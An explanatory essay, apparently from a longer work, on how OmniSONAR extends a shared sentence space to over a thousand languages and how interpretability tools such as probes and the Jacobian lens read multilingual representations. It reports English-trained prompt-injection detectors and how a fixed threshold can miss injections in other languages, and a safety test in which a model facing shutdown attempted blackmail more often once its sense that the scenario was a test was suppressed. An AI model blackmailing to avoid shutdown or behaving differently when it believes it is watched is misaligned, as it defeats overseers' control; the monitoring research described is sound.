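The Large Concept Model could summarize Welsh news although it was trained only on English, because SONAR could already turn Welsh sentences into vectors. If this works in general, supporting a new language only requires training the encoder on it, and every model that takes the encoder's vectors as input can then use the language. But SONAR covers 200 languages, and thousands of others have far less translated text for training an encoder.

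*Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) describes OmniSONAR, Meta's attempt to build an encoder that supports many languages. Meta trained it on about 4,200 language varieties and tested it on 1,560 languages.

### A student learns a fixed space

The researchers first built OmniSONAR-200, an encoder for 200 languages, starting from Llama 3.2 1B, which officially supports eight. Like SONAR, the new encoder turns each sentence into 1,024 numbers, and a decoder has to write a translation from them.

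They then made a copy of this encoder, the student, and froze the original, the teacher. Breton, for example, isn't one of the teacher's 200 languages. To learn it, the student goes through many pairs like this one:

1. Take a Breton sentence and its French translation.
2. The teacher encodes the French sentence as a vector, z.
3. The student encodes the Breton sentence as a vector, x.
4. Training adjusts the student so that x moves towards z.

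The teacher stays fixed, so the student only has to learn to match vectors that already exist. A decoder or classifier that works with the teacher's vectors should then also work with the student's vectors for Breton. The student also continues training on the original 200 languages so that it doesn't forget them. The training run took about a day on 48 graphics processors.

One text in every pair has to be in a language the teacher supports. A Breton text with only a Cornish translation would not help, because the teacher supports neither language.

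### Why the student needs two kinds of error

The first error is the squared distance between the two vectors:

squared error = ‖x − z‖²

The second, the contrastive error, also uses the teacher's vectors zₖ for the other sentences in the same batch of training examples:

contrastive error = −log [ exp(τ cos(x, z)) / Σₖ exp(τ cos(x, zₖ)) ]

The sum includes z itself. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. The contrastive error is low when x is closer in direction to the right translation than to any other sentence, and τ controls how much small differences count.

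Suppose that vectors have two numbers, that the right translation is at (1, 0) and that one other sentence is at (0.8, 0.6). With τ = 60, the value the researchers used for new languages, the errors are:

| Student's vector | Squared error | Contrastive error |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| (0.9, −0.3) | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| (2.7, −0.9) | 3.70 | 0.00 |

The first vector is near the right translation but points equally towards the wrong one, so a search by direction couldn't choose between them. The second has the same squared error but points clearly towards the right translation. The third points in the same direction as the second but is three times as long. A search by direction would still find the right translation, but if a decoder was trained on the teacher's vectors, its training won't have included any like this one.

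The researchers' trials are consistent with this. When they dropped the squared error for the original 200 languages, search was as accurate as before, but the score for translation from those languages fell from 56.0 to 31.0. For the new languages, search and translation both collapsed without the contrastive error, and too much weight on the squared error also made search worse. Janeiro and colleagues think that a language with little text gives the student too few examples to copy the teacher's space exactly. In the final version, the student is trained on new languages with the contrastive error plus a tenth of the squared error.

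The paper explains τ less convincingly. It sets τ to 60 for new languages and 10 for the original ones, saying that a larger value makes the comparison gentler. In the formula, a larger value makes the comparison stricter, so the setting must have worked for some other reason.

Contrastive training had already helped to build the teacher. SONAR pulled translations together by reducing the squared distance between their vectors, but a model can do this simply by shrinking all its vectors, which makes sentences no easier to tell apart. A model that is still building its space can take this shortcut, whereas a student can't because its targets are fixed. In short trials on the 200 languages, replacing the squared distance with a contrastive error lowered the search error from 12.5% to 9.0%.

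Adding altered sentences, such as one with a different number, as wrong answers lowered it further, to 7.1%. These examples may also have made the encoder rely too heavily on matching numbers. OmniSONAR matched a Portuguese sentence about 15 cm of rain with an English one about 15 inches, when the correct translation said 6 inches.

### 1,560 translations of John's Gospel

The main test uses 400 verses from the Gospel of John. In the search part, the encoder must match each verse to its English translation, and random guessing would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

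The researchers scored translations into English with chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with a human one. Even unrelated English sentences share many letter sequences, so a translation that scores near 20 conveys very little of the original meaning.

| | Teacher (OmniSONAR-200) | OmniSONAR |
|---|---|---|
| Search error, 1,560 Bible languages | 59.4% | 3.9% |
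| Translation, 1,560 Bible languages | 20.9 | 41.3 |
| Search error, original 200 languages | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| Translation, original 200 languages | 55.2 | 55.4 |

The last two rows come from general text, where the search is harder because the candidates include altered sentences, as in SONAR's tests. OmniSONAR gained over a thousand languages with almost no loss on the first 200.

The Bible scores need careful interpretation because the researchers held out only the Gospel of John and trained on the rest of the Bible. They used John's first ten chapters to choose settings and the other eleven for the final test. John differs more from the other three gospels than they do from one another, but it shares many names and events with them, and some sayings, such as the line in John 12 about losing one's life by loving it. The training data also included text in 700 languages from the Jehovah's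 Witnesses' website, which could quote John. The decoder started from Llama, whose own training data almost certainly included John in English many times, and this might help the decoder complete a verse from an imprecise vector.

For a typical new language, the Bible probably supplied nearly all the training data. Most of the Bible texts had around 7,000 verses, roughly the New Testament without John. The researchers paired each verse with its translation in five major languages, which makes about 35,000 pairs, almost exactly the median number of training pairs per language when they grouped the languages by family.

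BOUQuET, a test with several kinds of text in 177 languages, gives a better idea of ordinary use. SONAR's search error on it was 32.2% and OmniSONAR's was 16.4%. About 40% of the languages are outside the original 200. If those languages account for nearly all of OmniSONAR's errors, their error rate is around 40%, ten times the Bible figure.

OmniSONAR's lead over other systems also shrinks outside the Bible. Its translation score was 15 points above that of Google's Gemma 3 27B on the Bible but only half a point above on BOUQuET. Matching Gemma is still impressive for a much smaller system that has to pass everything through a single vector. But the 3.9% error was measured on matching scripture, so it doesn't show how well OmniSONAR would handle a text message or a medical leaflet.

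### Do more languages help or hurt?

Because languages share a model's limited parameters, each new one might leave less capacity for the others. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality the "curse of multilinguality". In early work, adding languages improved performance up to a point, especially for low-resource languages, and then began to reduce it.

The evidence since then has been mixed. *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023) cites work that attributes the loss to poor tokenization of individual languages rather than too few parameters, and other work in which low-resource languages did better in a multilingual model than in a monolingual one. *Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language* (2024) compared models trained on the same total amount of text in one, two, three and four languages, and found no significant loss. But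 the languages were English, French, German and Spanish, and the text in the other three was translated from the English, so each model was largely learning the same content.

*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) separates the effect of adding languages from the effect of training on less English text, which happen together when the training budget is fixed. When the researchers kept the amount of English the same, adding languages did not make the model worse at English. Some of the harm they did see came from repeating text in very low-resource languages too often, because much of it is noisy. They call this a "curse of data quality".

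With OmniSONAR, Janeiro and colleagues could test far more languages. They trained a series of encoders on increasing numbers of languages, added in two different orders, and tested each encoder on all 1,560 Bible languages, including those it hadn't seen.

In the first experiment, training began with the languages that had the most data. This also improved results for languages not yet added. For the group with the least data, the search error fell from about 60% to 40% before the encoder had been trained on any of them. In the second experiment, training began with the Indo-European languages and then added other families. Languages not yet added improved by only 2 to 5 points, because none of their relatives were in the training data.

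The difference makes sense because training on Welsh helps an encoder learn Breton, which has related words and similar grammar, but hardly helps it learn Quechua. The second order also showed the curse. Encoders usually did best on a group of languages soon after adding it and got worse on it as they added unrelated families. Translation suffered more than search, presumably because a vector can lose a lot of detail and still be nearest to the right verse.

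A speech translation experiment suggests that a new language is easier to support when the training data includes a close relative. Researchers trained a speech encoder without ten languages that resemble others in its training data, then used it to translate those ten into English. Asturian, a close relative of Spanish, scored 27.1 BLEU, compared with 29.4 when the encoder had trained on it. Maltese, which is related to Arabic but takes much of its vocabulary from Italian, scored 7.2, compared with 34.4.

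A model can't transfer much to a language without relatives in the training data, but it can still learn that language from a small amount of its text. Janeiro and colleagues' conclusion that "data quantity cannot overcome linguistic distance" is too strong, because it applies only to languages the encoder has never seen. An error of 40% is still poor, and the final model reached 3.9% across about 150 language families, usually with a few tens of thousands of pairs per language.

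### Word fragments and relatives

To find out what makes a language easy to add, the researchers trained a program to predict the scores of the 1,420 new languages from facts about each one. They then shuffled one fact at a time among the languages. The more the predictions worsened, the more the program had relied on that fact.

| Fact about the language | Importance for translation | Importance for search |
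|---|---|---|
| Tokens per sentence | 22.6 | 5.1 |
| Training pairs in related languages | 14.2 | 4.5 |
| Training pairs in the language itself | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Latitude | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Dictionary entries | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Related languages mattered almost as much as the language's own data, and slightly more for translation. The program reportedly explained over 91% of the variation, but it was probably less accurate on languages it hadn't trained on. For those languages, its errors were 48.5% lower than a baseline's for translation and 24.8% lower for search. If the baseline guessed the average, the program explained about 73% of the variation for translation and 43% for search.

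A vocabulary that splits a language into smaller pieces needs more tokens per sentence. Llama 3's original vocabulary needed an average of 79 tokens per sentence across the 200 languages, and the version extended for OmniSONAR-200 needed 44. For Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, the extended vocabulary needed less than a sixth as many tokens as the original.

Because fragmentation was the best predictor of translation quality, one would expect a better vocabulary to raise the scores a lot. The researchers tested this by training the student with vocabularies of different sizes. These are the results on the first ten chapters of John:

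| Vocabulary | Tokens per sentence | Search error | Translation | Sentences per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 73.2 | 4.6% | 37.5 | 263 |
| 64,000 | 57.3 | 4.8% | 37.7 | 362 |
| 256,000 (final choice) | 50.3 | 4.8% | 37.7 | 428 |
| 512,000 | 47.4 | 4.6% | 38.2 | 453 |

The largest vocabulary mainly improved speed. It cut the number of tokens by about a third but barely changed the scores. It helped somewhat more on a test of general text that includes a few new languages, where it raised the translation score from 43.7 to 46.0.

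So fragmentation predicts how well a model learns a new language but isn't the main cause, at least for an encoder. Languages with long, complicated words tend to split into many tokens, and so do languages unlike those in Llama's training data. Either trait could make a language hard to learn whatever the vocabulary. Fragmentation may do more harm in a model that has to write the language, since it must get every token right in turn.

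### Spectrum: English training, other languages at test time

Meta built Spectrum to test whether support for a new language extends to harder tasks than finding the right verse. Spectrum answers questions about whole documents. It splits a document into sentences, encodes each with OmniSONAR, and passes the vectors through another network to Llama 3.2 3B, which writes the answer as ordinary tokens. Unlike the Large Concept Model, Spectrum uses sentence vectors only for its input.

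The researchers trained the added network and the connections to Llama, and later Llama itself, entirely on English text. They compared Spectrum with two ordinary Llama models on three tests:

- XBelebele has reading comprehension questions about passages in 122 language varieties, with four possible answers.
- SIB-200 asks for the topic of a sentence in about 200 languages.
- Taxi1500 asks for the topic of a Bible verse in about 1,500 languages.

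| Accuracy | XBelebele | SIB-200 | Taxi1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.0% | 65.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 66.1% | 24.2% |
| Spectrum | 61.9% | 80.0% | 36.9% |

Spectrum beats the model it was built on in all three tests. XBelebele is the fairest comparison, because Spectrum was trained on English examples from the other two, and there it scored just below the 8B model. Spectrum has about 11 billion parameters including the encoder, but by the paper's calculation it needs about as much computation as the 3B model, since it processes only one vector per sentence.

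The gain also depended on the language. An earlier test, run before Spectrum was trained to follow instructions, involved choosing the right ending for a passage. Spectrum did worse than Llama 3.2 3B in English but nearly ten points better in low-resource languages. Using sentence vectors seems to hurt performance in languages that Llama already handles well and help in those it doesn't.

Spectrum could even answer questions about recordings, although it had never trained on speech. Its accuracy was 62.7% on recorded passages from a spoken version of XBelebele and 63.6% on the same passages as text. OmniSONAR's speech encoder had learned, by the same teacher-and-student method, to give a spoken sentence the same vector as its transcript, so Spectrum received nearly the same input either way.

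As with the Large Concept Model, there is no comparison with an ordinary model that first translates the passage into English. That comparison would have been easy to make here, because OmniSONAR has a decoder that could translate the passage.

Spectrum's largest limitation is that the other languages appear only in the passage, while the questions, answer options and answers are all in English. A student who reads only Khmer could give Spectrum a Khmer textbook but couldn't ask about it in Khmer or read the English reply.

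### Adding a language to an ordinary model

People expect ordinary language models to both read and write a language, and these models have no frozen teacher and no single vector per sentence. Developers usually add a language by changing the model's vocabulary and then continuing its training. They may also try to align the new language with the model's shared concept space.

A model's vocabulary affects how quickly it can process a new language. *TokAlign++* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3, whose vocabulary compresses Armenian text poorly, so the same content takes more tokens and longer to process. With Armenian tokens added to the vocabulary, the text takes fewer tokens, but each new token needs a list of numbers to start from, and random numbers work badly.

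A new token often starts with the average of the numbers for the pieces that the old vocabulary would have used. If the old vocabulary split the Breton word *levr* ("book") into *le* and *vr*, the new token would start halfway between them. Neither piece has anything to do with books, so the model would still have to learn the meaning. *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment* (2026) ties new tokens to the model's representations of English, which should put *levr* close to "book" from the start. This method adds an eighth as many parameters as ordinary expansion. New tokens also start with the distinctions that English makes, so those for the French words *fleuve* and *rivière* would presumably both start near "river".

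Continued training then teaches the model to use the new tokens. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes the procedure for an 8-billion-parameter model that runs on users' own devices. The developers copied the numbers for tokens that stayed the same and used averages for the new ones. They first trained only these numbers, then trained the whole model on a balanced mixture of languages. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a translation project with a similar range to OmniSONAR's, doubled Llama 3's vocabulary to 256,000 tokens to cover about 1,500 languages. *Effective vocabulary expansion of multilingual language models for extremely low-resource languages* (2026) combines a new way of setting the starting numbers with continued training for languages that have too little text to train a model from scratch.

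Adding a step to teach OmniSONAR's student model its new vocabulary before its new languages raised the Bible translation score slightly, from 37.1 to 37.7, and left the search error unchanged. A model that writes in the new tokens might benefit more.

Starting from an existing model made a much bigger difference. When the developers trained a translator for the 200 languages, it scored 42.7 if it started from Llama and 36.6 if it started from random numbers. Llama officially supports only eight of those languages, so much of what it had learned must have been useful in others. The training runs were short, and the translator that started from random numbers would probably have caught up somewhat with more training.

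Fine-tuning can also bring languages closer together inside the model. Developers often have examples of a task, such as classifying documents, in only a few of the languages a model supports. *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) first measured how reliably a sentence's translation could be found from its hidden state in Llama 3 or Qwen 2.5, across 35 languages. Matching worked best in the middle layers, and languages that matched better tended to benefit more from training in another language. The paper then alternated between training on the task and training the middle layers to give translations similar hidden states, which improved performance in languages with no task examples.

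The improvement is better evidence than the correlation that the shared space itself helps, because the correlation could arise from models being better at everything in languages with more text. But the method needs translated sentences to align, so it is limited by the shortage of parallel text instead of the shortage of task examples.

### What a new language still needs

A shared space greatly reduces the data needed to support reading in a new language. With around 35,000 pairs, a language can join a space that took billions of pairs to build. Skills learned in other languages then need almost no extra training to work in the new one. With OmniSONAR's vectors, a classifier trained to identify topics in French sentences was on average 99.4% as accurate in the other 199 languages of SIB-200.

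The new language still needs some parallel text, and the kind of text matters as well as the amount. The New Testament, for example, doesn't mention vaccines or passwords. OmniSONAR's training data included entries from PanLex, a dictionary collection covering thousands of languages, which could supply some of the missing words. Dictionary entries hardly affected the predicted scores, but those scores came from John's Gospel, where modern words would be no help. A few thousand translated sentences about health, farming or school would probably help everyday use more than another version of the Bible.

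Suitable tokens come next. In an encoder they mainly save time and money, but they probably matter more in a model that has to generate text in the language.

Producing text in a new language is the hardest ability to get from a shared space. Ordinary models often represent the right word in their middle layers but fail to produce it in a poorly supported language. OmniSONAR doesn't attempt this for its new languages. All its Bible translations are into English, and its decoder learned to write only the original 200 languages. It could interpret a Breton speaker's sentence, but the speaker would have to read the reply in another language, such as French.

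## Can people read what a language-independent representation says?

Sentence vectors and hidden states are lists of numbers that nobody can read directly, but people can inspect them with a detector or a readout. A detector tests for one thing chosen in advance, such as whether the model has registered an attempt to manipulate it. A readout turns the numbers into words.

Shared concepts should reduce the work of building detectors, because one built from English text could work in every language. But they can also make readouts misleading. If the readout is in English, *fleuve* and *rivière* may both appear as "river", and an inspector might conclude that the model has lost the distinction between them when it is still using it.

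### Detectors trained on English

One practical test concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping an AI agent will follow them. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen3-8B's hidden states to detect whether the agent had come across such instructions. The scores below are AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random case with an injection above a random case without one, so guessing would score 0.5.

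| Probe trained on | Tested on English | Tested on Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.975 | 0.940 |
| Chinese | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| Both | 0.972 | 0.981 |

The probes scored only two to four points lower when applied to the other language. Part of that drop may be unrelated to representations, because the agent sometimes acted differently in the two languages. The correct label differed between English and Chinese in 12% of the matched pairs.

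These scores may still overstate how well an English detector would work in practice. If a hidden state is roughly a sum of meaning and language, a linear probe with weights w gives it the score

w · h = w · meaning + w · language

The language term adds the same amount to every Chinese score, so it doesn't change their order or the AUROC. But a detector also needs a threshold. Suppose English cases score 7 with an injection and 3 without, and the threshold is 5. If the language term lowers every Chinese score by 3, Chinese cases score 4 with an injection and 0 without. The ranking is still perfect, but the detector misses every Chinese injection. A detector might therefore need a few examples in each language to set its threshold, even if it needs none to learn the concept.

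English and Chinese are also an easy pair for a model from a Chinese company. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) tests probes that detect subject–verb agreement errors in 17 languages, using an older model, XGLM-1.7B. The more two languages differed in grammar, the worse a probe trained on one did on the other, with a correlation of −0.66 over 272 pairings. But for four languages, the probe did no better than chance even on the language it was trained on, so it had nothing to transfer. Without those four, the correlation was −0.47, and grammatical difference explained about half as much of the variation.

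Two studies of grammaticality in general also found transfer from English. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), probes trained on English worked to some extent on Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, while probes trained on other languages transferred less well. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that English, German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin share encodings of grammaticality.

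How well a probe transfers between languages also depends on the layer it is trained on. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict how difficult a question is. Probes on shallow layers transferred best, although deeper layers gave the best results within a language. At the layer that was best within a language, Llama 3.1 8B's rank correlation with difficulty was 0.177 lower when the probe was tested on a different language. Someone who tuned a detector only on English would therefore probably choose the wrong layer for other languages. Choosing the shallow layer instead would lose little accuracy, because it was nearly as good for the original language.

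Detectors built from sparse-autoencoder features can transfer between languages even when the most important features differ. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), a classifier trained on English scored an F1 of 0.888 on Russian, or 0.903 with an instruction-tuned model. Yet the 20 most important features in English often had an overlap of only 0.06 to 0.26 with the top 20 in another language. Presumably several features carry similar information, so it would be risky to monitor other languages with a single feature that worked in English.

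These studies use only probes and classifiers, but *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) also uses interventions. Its probes for negation transferred with high accuracy between most pairs of four languages. Its intervention reversed the output in 30 of 44 Chinese cases, across six models, that expressed negation with a prefix or an antonym, so it seems to affect more than the word "not".

Other properties may vary more between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) concludes that the character a model takes on as an assistant varies with the language, so a detector for changes in that character might need a different baseline for each language.

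### How the Jacobian lens works

A detector can find only the concepts that people choose to look for. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists words that a hidden state makes a model more likely to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

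The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to a middle-layer state. The J-lens first estimates what the remaining layers would do to the state. Suppose a researcher nudges one number in the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, then measures how every number in the final layer changes, at that position and all later ones. Repeating this for each number gives a table of rates of change, called a Jacobian. The J-lens averages these tables over about a thousand ordinary texts:

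J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over texts and positions with t′ ≥ t

It then reads a state h at layer ℓ with

lens(h) = softmax(W · rescale(J(ℓ) h))

where W is the unembedding matrix. If J(ℓ) left every state unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

A state with two numbers shows the difference. Let the middle-layer state be (3, 1), and let the unembedding rows be (1, 0) for "web" and (0, 1) for "spider". The logit lens gives "web" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 1. Now suppose that raising the first number by 1 raises the final numbers by 0.2 and 0.9 on average, and that raising the second by 1 raises only the second final number, by 0.3. Then

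J h = (0.2 × 3, 0.9 × 3 + 0.3 × 1) = (0.6, 3.0)

and, leaving out the rescaling, the J-lens puts "spider" first. The first number looked like "web" only because later layers had not yet moved its content to where the unembedding matrix expects it.

Averaging removes effects specific to one text and keeps the words that a state generally makes the model more likely to say. Because the method also counts later positions, a word can appear on the list long before the model writes it, or even if it never does.

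Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens and the logit lens on six sets of prompts with a known unspoken step. The J-lens revealed the step more often on all six, by a modest margin for two-step facts and a substantial one for multilingual prompts. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the unspoken step changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens direction.

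Each layer has one J-lens direction for every token in the vocabulary. That is more directions than there are numbers in a hidden state, so a long enough combination of them could generally reproduce any state. The researchers therefore consider only short combinations:

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every a ≥ 0 and k usually at most 25

Here each v is the direction for one token, and each a is its strength. The J-space is the set of states that such a sum can match exactly. Real hidden states lie mostly outside it. In the layers the researchers measured, the best short combination never explained more than 10% of the variation in hidden states beyond what random directions could.

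### Exchanging France for China

To test whether the model uses the words on the list, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged pairs of them. For France and China, they measured how strongly each direction was present and swapped the two amounts:

h ← h + (c_France − c_China)(v_China − v_France)

where c is the amount and v is the direction. The rest of the state stayed the same. The swap changed the model's answers about France's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language account, adds that the currency became the yuan. A single shared representation of the country seems to supply all four answers.

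This example comes from the category where the method works best. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps produced the intended answer, and 101 did so at double strength. The 76 included 42 of the 48 country swaps and none of the 48 number-word swaps. Swaps tended to fail when the original word was only weakly present. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in a form that the number tokens don't match.

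Another experiment tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the hidden state. The researchers used two-step questions with an unspoken step, such as a question about China that never names the country. Without using the lens, they represented that step by averaging hidden states over other prompts that implied it. They then split this representation into a J-space part, which typically accounted for only 10 to 15% of its variation, and a remainder. They swapped each part for its counterpart from another concept.

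| What the researchers exchanged | Answers that followed the exchange |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged representation | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The last row is the most informative because it shows that most of the remainder's effect disappeared when the remainder could no longer change the J-space. The remainder had therefore worked largely through those same directions. For this kind of question, the readable part is small but accounts for most of the effect.

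The researchers also suppressed the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across the widest band of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero. It could still write fluently, and its scores for recognising sentiment, judging grammar and answering multiple-choice questions stayed at or near normal. Its summaries, sonnets and translations became much worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Removing more directions, or removing them in later layers, tended to make the text less coherent, so the impaired abilities aren't completely separate from fluent writing.

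The damaged abilities include translation but not writing in a language. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", it said the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. In every case, "Spanish" was on the list an inspector would see, but it controlled only what the model said about the language, not which language it wrote in. The inspector could not tell which of the two the word would affect without intervening.

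### Chinese text and English words

In one test, the model had to give the opposite of the Chinese word for "small". In its middle layers, the J-lens showed "big" and "bigger", alongside the Chinese answer 大 and the English word "Chinese". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长, Chinese for "long". They suggest that the model "in some sense" thinks in English.

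The swap shows that the English directions affect a Chinese answer, but it doesn't show that the concept is English. As in the steering experiments of Schut and colleagues, the direction for "big" may consist mostly of a concept that Chinese shares. Repeating the swap with Chinese or Spanish directions would help test this. If these changed the answer equally well, the English words would be just one set of labels for a shared concept.

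When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results in one transcript, the lens readout included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", along with the Chinese character for "fake". That character is weak evidence that the model was thinking in Chinese. The researchers also applied the lens to components that help write French words. The input side of one component matched the words for "water" in several languages, as well as common French words such as *avec*. Its output side matched *eau*, the French word for "water", and fragments that begin that word. This component apparently turns a shared concept into the start of a French word.

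The mixture of languages could make monitoring less reliable. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 words and fragments such as "fake" and "fictional", the model said that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. A monitor that searched for those words would therefore have tracked something that affected behaviour, but it could miss the same concept if it appeared only under a Chinese or Russian word.

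The lens can only list single tokens, so it is biased towards languages whose words are more often single tokens. Harrasse and colleagues found that even a vocabulary built to treat languages equally can break Arabic words into mostly meaningless pieces. A concept that belongs equally to Arabic and English is therefore more likely to appear under its English name, and one that only Arabic has a word for may appear as fragments or not at all.

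### What the word list leaves out

The single-token limit also affects English, where "blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write short passages for each of about 12,700 common words, with every passage ending just before its word would appear. For each word, they averaged the hidden states at the ends of its passages and compared the result with the averages for other words. The resulting "template lens" handled long words about as well as short ones, though it sometimes returned the final answer too early instead of the intermediate step. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the same problem. A researcher could build separate templates for *fleuve* and *rivière*, but would first have to decide that the distinction was worth looking for.

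The J-lens list also leaves out how concepts fit together. "Dog", "man" and "bite" could describe a dog biting a man or a man biting a dog. Universal Networking Language labels each concept's role, but the J-lens list doesn't, even if the model represents the roles elsewhere.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether the model has not yet formed concepts it could express in words, or whether the average over so many later layers is too crude to detect them.

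The J-lens list also leaves out much of what happens in later layers. Sentences in the past tense raised the score of a probe for tense by about six standard deviations, even after the researchers had removed the probe's J-space part, but the word "past" stayed far down the list. An inspector should worry about the same error with *fleuve* and *rivière*, because a distinction can be clearly present in a hidden state and absent from the listed words. One could check by removing the "river" direction from the states for both French words and seeing whether the remainder still determines which one the model writes.

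Outside researchers have begun to explain what the lens favours. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026), it preferentially finds "coherent" directions, roughly those whose effects grow strongly through the layers and stay consistent across positions. If so, the list could omit a concept that matters in a particular case because its effect is weak or highly context-dependent. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) interprets the list as an average over the outputs the model is expected to produce. It proposes a change that reportedly recovers intermediate concepts much better, which implies that the original lens misses some.

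The figure of 25 active words also overstates the number of separate ideas. The neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that several words may describe one object or scene. Later tests support them. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer. Translations of the same word would also inflate the count.

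Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who wrote one of the collected commentaries, reproduced some of the findings on an open model. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tried the lens on Gemma 3 4B with a sentence about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and led the list from layer 22 to 24, while the logit lens didn't return "spider" until after layer 26. The article calls variants of a word in several languages redundant or ambiguous. Its test shows that the readout isn't unique to Claude, but a single English example without a swap is little evidence of how well the lens works across languages.

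### Labelling features from examples

A person or another model can also put sparse autoencoder features into words, by labeling each feature from the texts that activate it most. These features cover more of the model than the J-lens does, because they can represent things no single word names, such as a grammatical pattern or a position in a document. In the layer where J-space features were most common, they made up only about 15% of the total, not counting those that simply trigger the next word.

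A label based on a feature's strongest examples can be wrong, because the examples may have more than one thing in common. Gurnee and colleagues found a feature that the J-lens connected with "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Its strongest examples included passages about neutron capture, a conference on graph algorithms and the expansion of the universe, so someone reading them might label the feature "technical writing". But the scientific texts turned out to include hoaxes and April Fools' papers. In a blackmail scenario, suppressing the feature reduced the number of runs in which the model called the scenario a test from 28 of 50 to 10 of 50. This supports the J-lens reading, since there is no obvious reason why suppressing a feature for technical writing would have this effect.

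Labels can be wrong in a similar way when all the examples are in one language. In English examples, a feature for polite requests and a feature for the word "please" may look identical. Running the autoencoder on Japanese text would show whether the feature is active there. Strengthening the feature while the model writes Japanese would test the label better, because it would show whether the feature makes the text more polite.

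A third kind of tool describes a hidden state in whole sentences. In a natural-language autoencoder, one model learns to write the description and another learns to rebuild the state from it. Sentences can express relations that a list of words can't, but the models may learn to use false descriptions that still help rebuild the state.

The tools disagreed about one multilingual case. A user wrote to Claude Opus 4.6 in English about drinking vodka alone at 3 a.m., and it replied entirely in Russian. According to the natural-language autoencoder, the model had taken the user for a Russian from the start, before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed nothing specifically Russian at those positions. The autoencoder's account was used as the correct answer in the comparison, so the comparison can't show which tool was right. A better test would be to replace the early states with those from a similar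 message by someone who is clearly not Russian, leave "vodka" in place, and see whether the model still answers in Russian.

### Turning a sentence vector back into words

Models like the Large Concept Model seem easier to inspect, because SONAR's decoder can already turn each vector into a sentence. An inspector who reads only Swahili could follow the output in Swahili. Unlike a list of words, a whole sentence also shows who did what to whom.

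The decoded sentence is faithful in that it is the sentence a user would see. But the Large Concept Model predicts the next vector from the earlier vectors, not from their decoded text, so small differences between vectors may disappear in the decoded words and still affect what comes next. The decoder also has to produce a sentence even when the vector doesn't clearly represent one. In the earlier example about Mia, the vector halfway between the two continuations might decode into a fluent sentence that shows no trace of there being two.

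Decoding a vector and encoding the result could test whether the words are faithful:

1. Take a vector x from the model's context and decode it into a sentence.
2. Encode the sentence as a new vector, x′.
3. Replace x with x′ and let the model continue.

If the continuation stays the same, the sentence contained the information from x that the model used. If it changes, either the sentence left something out or the encoder lost something from the sentence. Running the procedure on vectors from real sentences would show how much information the encoder and decoder lose by themselves.

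An inspector could also edit the decoded sentence before encoding it again, for example by changing six inches of rain to nine. A later sentence about total rainfall should then change to match. Numbers would be a hard test, because the vectors that Barrault and colleagues found most fragile often encoded sentences containing numbers.

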